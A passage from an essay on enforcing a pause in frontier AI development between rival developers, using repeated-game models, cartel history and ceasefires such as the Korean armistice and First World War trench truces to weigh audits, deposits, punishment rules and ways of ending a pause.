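| Tit-for-tat | Retaliate for one month | A single mistake starts a feud |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Usually retaliate, but sometimes forgive at random | Some real cheating goes unpunished |
| Tit-for-two-tats | Retaliate only after two breaches in a row | A rival can cheat every other month |
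| Contrite tit-for-tat | Retaliate, but accept punishment for one's own breach without hitting back | Does not help if the accusation was false |

A developer that cheats every other month against tit-for-two-tats averages 4, while its rival averages 1.5. Generous tit-for-tat is harder to exploit, provided it retaliates often enough. A developer that cheats for one month and then returns to the pause gains 2 at first, but loses 3 the following month if its rival retaliates. The rival can therefore forgive up to a third of breaches without making cheating profitable. It has to choose which ones at random, because a developer that knew which breaches would be forgiven could commit only those.

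### Punishing when nobody has cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models several firms that sell the same product and have agreed to restrict output to keep the price high. No firm can see how much the others produce. They all see the market price, but it can fall either because a firm overproduces or because demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then restrict output again.

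If the firms choose the trigger and the length of the punishment well, nobody cheats. Every firm can work this out, so they all know that a low price must have come from weak demand. They still punish, because otherwise a firm could overproduce without risk, and somebody would start doing it.

A pause with imperfect audits has the same structure. Suppose two developers see the result of a joint audit each month, and both race for a fixed number of months after a bad result. The chance of a bad result is 5 per cent if both have paused and 50 per cent if one has cheated. The payoffs are 5, 3 and 1 as before, and the monthly discount factor is 0.95. A developer that cheats for a month gains 2 but raises the chance of punishment by 45 percentage points. Three months of racing would reduce its total payoff by about 5.0, allowing for discounting and later false alarms. The expected loss from cheating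 is therefore 0.95 × 0.45 × 5.0, or about 2.1, which is just enough to outweigh the gain. Two months of racing would reduce the payoff by only 3.6, which is too little to deter cheating.

On average, these developers pause for 20 months, race for three because of a false alarm, and then start again. The quality of the audit makes a large difference:

| Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching a cheat | Shortest punishment that deters cheating | Share of time spent racing |
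|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 2 months | 2% |
| 5% | 50% | 3 months | 13% |
| 20% | 50% | 15 months | 75% |
| 25% | 50% | None is long enough | The pause fails |

In Green and Porter's example, firms check prices weekly and have a 2.5 per cent chance each week of setting off a ten-week punishment, so they have about one price war a year. Those numbers are close to estimates for the American railway freight cartel of the 1880s.

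A price war costs a railway money, but three months of racing would bring back the danger that the pause was meant to prevent. If the audit could identify the suspected developer, a fine from its deposit would deter cheating just as well as a return to racing. Innocent developers would sometimes be fined too, but if the fines went to the other members, the payments would roughly even out over time.

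### What cartels do

Cartels are useful evidence because their members limit output, or otherwise restrain competition, without courts to enforce the agreement. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed studies of cartels and found that they lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and others lasted for decades. The average may be misleading, because researchers can study only the cartels that authorities caught or that left records.

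Cheating was not always the main reason cartels ended. In 19 case studies, the most common cause was the entry of new competitors, which ended just over a third of the agreements. In a sample of 71 international cartels from between the world wars, cheating and disagreement together ended 24 per cent, fewer than the Second World War did. In other samples, they ended between 33 and 59 per cent. Many cartels also failed because members could not agree on new terms when conditions changed.

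The successful cartels put a lot of work into monitoring. Some sold everything through a joint agency, which left members little chance to cheat. European makers of cartonboard sent regular reports on their orders, production and sales to Fides, a company in Zurich, which added them up and returned only the totals. Makers of citric acid compared their sales every month. If a company sold more than its share in one year, it had to buy citric acid the next year from a company that had sold less than its share.

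In their later study, Levenstein and Suslow examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had caught since 1990. Half lasted seven years or more. Four fifths exchanged data on prices, production or sales, and a third had a scheme like the citric acid makers' for compensating members. Those with such a scheme were significantly less likely to break up. Only 19 per cent punished members, and these cartels were more likely to collapse. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that "cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels". Punishment may be a symptom of a failing cartel as well as a cause, but it clearly did not rescue many of them. Cartels were also less stable when a member was close to bankruptcy, since such a firm cares little about future profits. Similarly, a developer that is running out of money may be the one most likely to break a pause.

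#### The Sugar Institute

*Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) studies the Sugar Institute, a cartel founded in December 1927 by fourteen firms that refined nearly all the cane sugar in the United States. The paper draws on more than 500 pages of notes that an executive at one of the firms took on the Institute's meetings. The Institute banned secret discounts and every practice that could hide one, including special credit terms, free storage and unreported sales of "damaged" sugar, but it did not fix prices or output. Profit margins, as a share of the price, more than doubled.

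When a refiner suspected another of cheating, it usually raised the accusation at a weekly meeting before doing anything else. One company accused another of loading customers' barges for free, and the two argued about what "free on board" meant. In another case, an investigator produced an invoice that seemed to prove a forbidden sale, but the invoice turned out to be part of the refiner's bookkeeping. A refiner that had broken a rule typically confessed or blamed its broker, then stopped, and the others let the matter drop.

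If a refiner kept cheating, the others matched what it did. When one cut its freight charges, its rivals made the same cut rather than starting a general price war. The Institute made this matching almost automatic for late deliveries. Refiners reported their undelivered orders each week, and for a time all of them were allowed to take as long to deliver as the slowest. A refiner threatened to abandon the whole code only in the South, where firms were breaking many rules at once.

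Unlike the firms in Green and Porter's model, the refiners thus tolerated some cheating to avoid punishing the innocent. An AI pause could copy much of this, with a regular meeting, a short deadline for an accused developer to explain itself, and a rule that the others may respond only by matching the breach. A member that intended to depart from the terms would have to tell the others first, as the sugar refiners did. But quotas may be harder to agree on than rules about openness. The largest refiner twice proposed fixed market shares, and neither proposal was adopted.

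#### Where the comparison fails

A sugar refiner that cheated won some customers for a few weeks, but its rivals could win them back, and there was just as much sugar to sell the following year. If a month of secret AI research gives a developer a lead that its rivals can never close, they will have no later chance to punish it. Patience is sensible only for breaches too small to produce such a lead. Under a compute cap, rivals have time to discuss a reading of 17 per cent, but a month would be too long to spend discussing a hidden training run.

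Sugar refining also hardly changed during those years, while AI changes every few months. A cartel's members earn more as soon as they all hold back, but AI developers may not. Outsiders do threaten an AI pause, however, as they threatened the Institute. Foreign refiners supplied less than half a per cent of American sugar before the Institute was formed, 6 per cent in its first year and almost 15 per cent by 1933. Coca-Cola, the largest buyer, switched to them completely.

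### How the end of a pause affects its beginning

Suppose that a pause ends on 1 July and that the parties need two months to detect cheating. A company that secretly starts training on 1 May can't be punished, because by the time the others find out, everyone is free to race anyway. If they all expect cheating in May and June, they have no reason to comply in March and April either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month, back to the first day. Companies may not reason that far back, but even then the threat of punishment doesn't deter cheating in the last two months. In a stag hunt, this unraveling never starts, because each developer prefers to pause to the end as long as the others do.

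Members of real cartels noticed when they could no longer be punished. According to Levenstein and Suslow, the American company Dow had agreed to leave certain bromide markets to German producers. Dow began selling there as soon as war stopped the Germans from exporting, and so from retaliating.

A known end date also rewards secret preparation, like the Soviet Union's before it resumed nuclear tests in 1961. A company can collect data, design its next model and reserve chips without training anything, then start training when the pause ends on 1 July. Companies that suspect their rivals of preparing will prepare too, and will take people off safety work to do it. It is also hard to prove afterwards that a company started early, because a model released in September could have begun training in June or July.

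The most direct remedy is to keep holding the deposits after the pause ends, for longer than it takes to detect cheating. If examiners keep their access to the records until January, a company that cheats in May can still lose its money in the autumn. The parties could also permit open preparation from a fixed date, say 1 June, so that nobody gains by preparing secretly.

#### An end that nobody can predict

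The parties could hold a public lottery each month, with a 15 per cent chance of ending the pause each time. The pause would last 6.7 months on average, but no month would be known in advance to be the last, so a party that cheated would always risk losing the benefits of a longer pause. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, a detection lag of three months and a monthly discount factor of 0.97, this pause holds, whereas one with a fixed end after seven months unravels. But few governments would let a lottery decide when dangerous research resumes, and companies would want to be ready to restart every month.

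#### Renewal votes

A pause could instead expire unless its members renew it. If renewal has to be unanimous, any member can demand better terms at each vote, as the German steelmakers did by resigning. Cartel agreements before the Second World War typically ran for three to five years, and British ones were rarely renewed without substantial changes.

Voting early keeps the end of the pause at least six months away, as long as each vote passes. In January the members could vote on extending the pause from July to October, and in April on extending it from October to the following January. If a vote fails, the members face all the problems of a fixed end date, but they have six months to negotiate.

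#### Safety milestones

Pachocki has suggested a more principled way to end a pause. In an early September post quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common "until shared safety bars are established". His reason, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), was that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

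Ending the pause at a milestone ties the restart to the purpose of the pause. Nobody knows the date in advance, although the companies doing the safety research will see it coming before anyone else. The effects depend largely on who may resume when one company reaches the milestone. If only that company may resume, each company has a strong reason to do safety research and an equally strong reason to exaggerate its results. If every company may resume, some can leave the research to others. If all of them must wait until the last one reaches the milestone, the slowest can hold up the rest. A reasonable compromise would require the first company to publish its method and wait 30 days, then let each company resume once its own models pass the same test.

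Alaga and Schuett allow the threshold for resuming to be stricter than the threshold for pausing. This would be useful when tests are noisy, because a borderline model would otherwise set off one pause after another. There should also be a date for reviewing the milestone, in case it proves impossible to reach.

#### Resuming in stages

Developers could raise a compute cap in stages, from 15 per cent to 25, then 40, then 66, with an audit before each step. With the same number of researchers, the formula Tadepalli uses for software progress gives speeds of 51, 65, 80 and 100 per cent of full speed at those caps. If the cap went straight from 15 to 66 per cent, a company that raised its compute a month early would gain about half a month of full-speed progress. If it moved up one stage a month early, it would gain only four to six days, and it could lose permission for the next stage if caught.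 A company could still ignore the stages and go straight to 66 per cent, but examiners could detect that much more easily.

Ending the pause in stages also spreads out the jump in capabilities from a software overhang. Lifland and colleagues want capabilities to advance only when there is a strong case that the next step is safe, and developers could apply that test at each stage. If one stage goes badly, they can stay at that level without negotiating a new pause. The final step still removes the cap, but the compute reports and deposits can continue afterwards.

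## What ceasefires show about pauses between enemies

Armies have stopped fighting by agreement thousands of times, often while each side expected the other to cheat. A ceasefire stops the shooting but leaves the dispute unsettled. Page Fortna, a political scientist at Columbia University, noted in Good Authority in January 2025 that a ceasefire is binding but that no world government exists to enforce it.

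Fortna was writing about Israel and Hamas, which had just agreed to stop fighting in phases, much as developers might restart in stages. During the first six weeks, Hamas would release a few hostages at a time in exchange for Palestinian prisoners, so neither side risked much by going first. The two sides still had to negotiate the second phase. Fortna expected the danger to be greatest at the start and again when the first phase ended. That phase ended on 1 March without a deal on the second, and Israel resumed heavy bombing on 18 March. Developers would do better to agree on the terms of every stage before the first one begins.

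### The parts of a ceasefire

The agreement that stopped the Korean War has most of the usual parts. The United Nations Command, led by the United States, signed it with the North Korean and Chinese commanders on 27 July 1953. Under the *Armistice Agreement for the Restoration of the South Korean State* (1953):

- Both sides had to stop fighting twelve hours after the signing, which left time for the order to reach every unit.
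- Each side had to withdraw two kilometres from an agreed line within 72 hours, which created a demilitarized zone four kilometres wide.
- Neither side could bring reinforcements into Korea. Each could rotate up to 35,000 troops a month, man for man, and could replace a worn-out weapon only with one of the same type and effectiveness.
- A joint commission of five officers from each side, with no chairman, would meet daily and settle violations by negotiation.
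- Inspectors from four countries that had not fought would watch five ports of entry on each side. The UN Command chose Sweden and Switzerland, and the other side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The inspectors could count weapons but not examine secret designs.
- If somebody reported a violation in the demilitarized zone, either side could send up to half of the available joint observer teams without asking the other.

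### Whether stronger agreements last longer

In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Fortna tested whether such provisions matter by studying 48 ceasefires in wars between states from 1946 to the 1990s. She used hazard analysis, which estimates the risk that fighting will resume at a given moment if peace has lasted until then. Peace lasted longer after stronger agreements. She singles out demilitarized zones, explicit guarantees by outside powers, peacekeepers and joint commissions, but not limits on weapons.

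Enemies who are ready for peace may also find it easier to sign a detailed agreement, so the agreement might only reflect a peace that would have lasted anyway. Fortna therefore controlled for other things that affect the chance of a new war, including how decisively one side had won, how destructive the war had been and how strong the two sides were.

A simple comparison of strong and weak agreements can exaggerate or understate the benefit of strong ones, depending on which cases get them. Suppose fighting resumes in 20 per cent of easy cases and 60 per cent of hard ones, and a strong agreement halves either rate. If only the easy cases get strong agreements, the comparison gives 10 per cent against 60, which greatly exaggerates the benefit. If only the hard cases get them, it gives 30 per cent against 20, and strong agreements look harmful. Fortna found in her book *Peace Time* (2004)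 that states usually put more effort into an agreement when peace is harder to keep, so a simple comparison would tend to understate the benefit.

This is fairly good evidence, but 48 is a small number of cases for separating the effects of so many provisions, and no control variable measures what leaders privately intend. Hidden intentions would cause the same problem with AI developers, because a company that readily accepts an auditor may never have planned to cheat.

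Fortna writes in Good Authority that peacekeeping can reduce the risk of another war by 80 per cent. If that reduction applies at every moment, and half of a group of ceasefires would fail within ten years without peacekeepers, about 13 per cent would fail with them. Of the four measures she discusses, peacekeeping and guarantees rely on outsiders with power of their own. The parties can run only the other two, demilitarized zones and joint commissions, by themselves.

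### Many ceasefires for each war

Civil wars provide far more cases. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) lists 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020. These include one-sided promises and purely verbal arrangements, so a ceasefire evidently does not need elaborate monitoring to begin. It is harder to say whether monitoring makes a ceasefire last, because mediators may send monitors to the conflicts that need them most.

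The total averages about 20 ceasefires per conflict, though some conflicts had many more than others. Enemies in civil wars do not follow a grim trigger strategy, in which one breach ends cooperation for good. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of leading to a lasting peace, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts would succeed is 88 per cent. AI developers could also try again after a failed pause, but they might get only two or three attempts before one of them gained a decisive lead.

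*Costs and Cover* (Clayton et al., 2022) argues that warring parties are more likely to accept a ceasefire when violence is intense and when they have political cover, for example from a mediator. Ceasefires are less likely while foreign governments support the state against the rebels. Likewise, an accident like the Hugging Face break-in may make a pause between AI developers easier to agree on, and investors who keep funding the race probably make it harder.

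### Truces in the trenches

Some ceasefires were never written down. During the First World War, many British and German units on the Western Front avoided killing each other for long periods. The sociologist Tony Ashworth documented this from the diaries, letters and memoirs of soldiers in nearly all of the 57 British divisions. Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) uses Ashworth's evidence to argue that the units were in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

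Restraint often started with meals. By November 1914, both sides were bringing up rations after dark, and neither fired on the other's carriers. Commanders court-martialled some soldiers who arranged truces by shouting across no-man's-land, so later truces were mostly silent. Some of these began when bad weather stopped the shooting and the units did not resume it after the weather improved.

Each side could see and hear whether the other was keeping the peace, and could respond to a breach within minutes. Snipers shot holes in cottage walls to show what they could do if they had to. Replies to real attacks were often two or three times as strong, which is harsher than tit-for-tat. About every eight days a new battalion took over a stretch of trench, and the departing battalion explained the local understandings to it. The artillery was a weak point because it sat further back, where the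 enemy could not easily hit it in return. The infantry therefore brought the artillery's observers treats and asked them not to start trouble.

The generals wanted fighting but couldn't tell who was aiming to miss. In some sectors the guns fired at the same spot at the same time each evening, which looked aggressive to headquarters but didn't harm the enemy. One unit kept a coil of German barbed wire and sent in a piece whenever headquarters asked for proof of a patrol. The same trick would work on an auditor who lets a company choose its own samples.

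Raids, attacks on the enemy's trench by between ten and 200 men, finally ended the truces. Headquarters could check that a raid had taken place because it produced prisoners if it succeeded and casualties if it failed. Neither side knew when the next raid would come, and the desire for revenge made the truces even harder to keep. No authority stood above both armies, but each army's command could order its own soldiers to raid, and those orders destroyed the truces. AI companies are in a similar position. Even if American and Chinese developers trusted one another, either government could order its own companies to resume development and demand new models as proof.

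In a 2010 blog post, *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years*, the statistician Andrew Gelman disputes that the trenches were a prisoner's dilemma. He doubts that soldiers were tempted to shoot in the first place. A reader objected that the same soldiers faced each other for months, but repetition only explains how people can resist a temptation, not whether they had one. Axelrod says they were tempted, because killing enemies now would help a unit survive if its generals later ordered a battle. That gain seems small beside the danger of provoking the men opposite. If Gelman is right, the truces were easier to keep than an AI pause would be, because a developer that secretly keeps training can gain a great deal.

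### What worked and what failed in Korea

The Korean armistice has lasted more than seventy years, but many of its provisions failed early. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) describes how the inspections went wrong. In the North, inspectors had to give two hours' notice and could not see original documents, and their findings always matched the North Korean reports exactly. The head of the Swedish delegation thought that effective control would take at least a hundred inspection sites on each side instead of five.

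In October 1953, the UN Command asked for an inspection of a northern airfield after reports that fighter planes had arrived there hidden in containers. The Polish and Czechoslovak members at first refused to send a team. When one went, it found no such containers, and the base commander refused to show it the flight records that might have settled when the planes at the base had arrived. The four countries could not agree on a report, and a tie was always likely because each side had chosen two of the members.

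Inspectors in the South faced similar restrictions from April 1954. The UN Command said that by 1956 it had filed 1,969 reports on military equipment, while the North had filed 162, none of which mentioned aircraft. On 31 May 1956 the command suspended inspections in the South, calling this a "remedial step" (U.S. Department of State, *Editorial Note*). In June 1957 it also suspended the ban on new weapons, which allowed the United States to bring nuclear weapons into South Korea. Both suspensions broke the armistice, which allowed changes only by mutual consent.

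Both sides filled even the demilitarized zone with weapons. The agreement let each side send in a limited number of civil police, and both soon sent combat soldiers wearing police armbands. Later they built fortifications, which the text did not specifically forbid. AI developers could similarly use an exemption for safety research as cover for work that a pause prohibits.

But the line between the armies held, and the joint commission gave the two sides a place to talk. In August 1976, North Korean soldiers killed two American officers who were supervising the pruning of a tree at the commission's meeting place. Three days later the UN Command cut the tree down, with a large force standing by, and did nothing more. North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, sent a message of regret through the commission, and the two sides then separated their guards at the meeting place. North Korea expelled the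 Czech inspectors in 1993, left the joint commission in 1994 and expelled the Polish inspectors in 1995 (Jonsson 2009, *Peace-keeping in the Korean Peninsula*), but war still did not resume.

Jonsson believes the neutral commission still contributed significantly to peace. The American troops who stayed in South Korea under a defence treaty of October 1953 probably contributed more. But the two sides dropped the failed parts without giving up the ceasefire. Developers could write their agreement so that a dispute over one provision, such as the conversion rates between chips, suspends only that provision.

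### Using the pause to rearm

Fortna warns that some parties agree to a ceasefire only to regroup. A ceasefire in January 1992 stopped most of the fighting between Croatia and the Serbs who held about a third of its territory. Croatia spent the next three years building up its army despite an arms embargo. In August 1995 it attacked and recaptured most of the area within four days.

A pause helps whichever side recovers faster. If one army has 100 units and adds two a month, while the other has 60 and adds six, they will be equal after ten months. The weaker army will want a long ceasefire, and the stronger army will want a short one or none. A developer with few chips but large orders on the way would have the same reason to favour a long pause.

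Rearming is a more basic problem for AI than for armies. Two armies can stop fighting while both prepare to fight again, but training a model is itself a form of preparation. It ordinarily harms nobody outside the company, just as a tank harms nobody while it is being unloaded at a port. A halt to training is therefore much more like the Korean armistice's ban on reinforcements than its order to stop shooting. The order has largely held since 1953, while the ban lasted less than four years, even on paper.

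### Groups that never signed

South Korea did not sign the armistice, although its side had fought mostly to defend it. Its president, Syngman Rhee, wanted to continue the war until Korea was united. In June 1953, days after the two sides agreed on how to handle prisoners of war, he tried to wreck the armistice by releasing about 27,000 North Korean prisoners. The United States used the defence treaty and aid to get him to accept the armistice.

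In civil wars, the government often faces several armed groups, and a group may split when its leaders agree to stop fighting. Braithwaite and Butcher (2023), in *Muddying the Waters*, attribute the failure of ceasefires partly to the make-up of armed movements. Research cited by Ari (2022) suggests that peace talks can affect how united rebel groups are and make it easier for new ones to enter the conflict.

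The ceasefire in the southern Philippines, one of the cases in *Ceasefires* (2025), survived both problems. The government and the Moro Islamic Liberation Front had joint ceasefire committees and foreign monitors. A faction that rejected the talks broke away around 2010 and went on fighting. In January 2015, police commandos entered the area to seize a wanted bomb-maker without warning the committees. They ran into fighters from both groups, and 44 of the commandos died. The committees helped to stop the fighting that day, and the ceasefire held, although parliament delayed the law meant to carry out the peace agreement.

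AI companies also split, as when people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. A pause on capabilities research would give the researchers who most want to continue that work a reason to leave for a company that has not signed. A small armed group can end a ceasefire with a single provocation, but such a company would first have to get near the frontier, which takes chips and time. Most new companies rent their chips, so the pause would be more secure if the large cloud companies signed it too.

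### What AI developers could copy

Most of the parts have some counterpart in AI:

| Part of a ceasefire | Counterpart among AI developers | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Stated hour | A date on which everyone stops | A developer can save a half-trained model and continue within minutes |
| Demilitarized zone | Research chips leased to outside customers | Nobody can see a program cross a line |
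| List of forbidden acts | Numerical limits on training and compute | New methods appear that the list does not cover |
| Ban on reinforcements | One-for-one replacement of chips | Better algorithms do not pass through a port |
| Joint commission | A regular meeting of the developers | Competition law may forbid it |
| Monitors | An auditor chosen jointly | The auditor has to look at secret work |
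| Peacekeepers and guarantors | Governments, for companies | The United States and China have nobody above them |

The biggest difference between a ceasefire and an AI pause is how quickly violations are detected. In the repeated game with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, a pause requires a monthly discount factor of at least 0.5 if punishment begins after a month. If it begins after a day, the requirement falls to 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion, so almost anybody is patient enough. Soldiers who hear a shot can respond within a day, while developers who wait for a fortnightly compute report are much closer to the monthly case.

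A demilitarized zone gives warning of an attack as well as preventing accidents, because an army has to cross it in full view first. Developers could create a similar delay by leasing their research chips to outside customers on contracts that take a month to cancel, and by requiring the cloud company or customer to tell the auditor about any cancellation. A developer that wanted to resume would then have to give its rivals a month's notice. This would not cover chips that the auditor did not know about.

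If developers copied the rule on replacing weapons, they would have to count chips by processing capacity. Even then, a company could improve its algorithms, and watching ports, as the inspectors in Korea did, would not reveal this. Those inspectors could in principle do their job without seeing secret designs, as arms control inspectors often have. An AI auditor working under the same restriction could count chips but could not learn what they were doing.

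The Korean procedure for incidents is easier to adapt. Each developer could have the right to call for two inspections of its rivals every quarter, which no company could block. The limit of two would prevent companies from harassing rivals with endless demands. The inspection team should have the right to see original records, and it should have an odd number of members so that it can always reach a decision.
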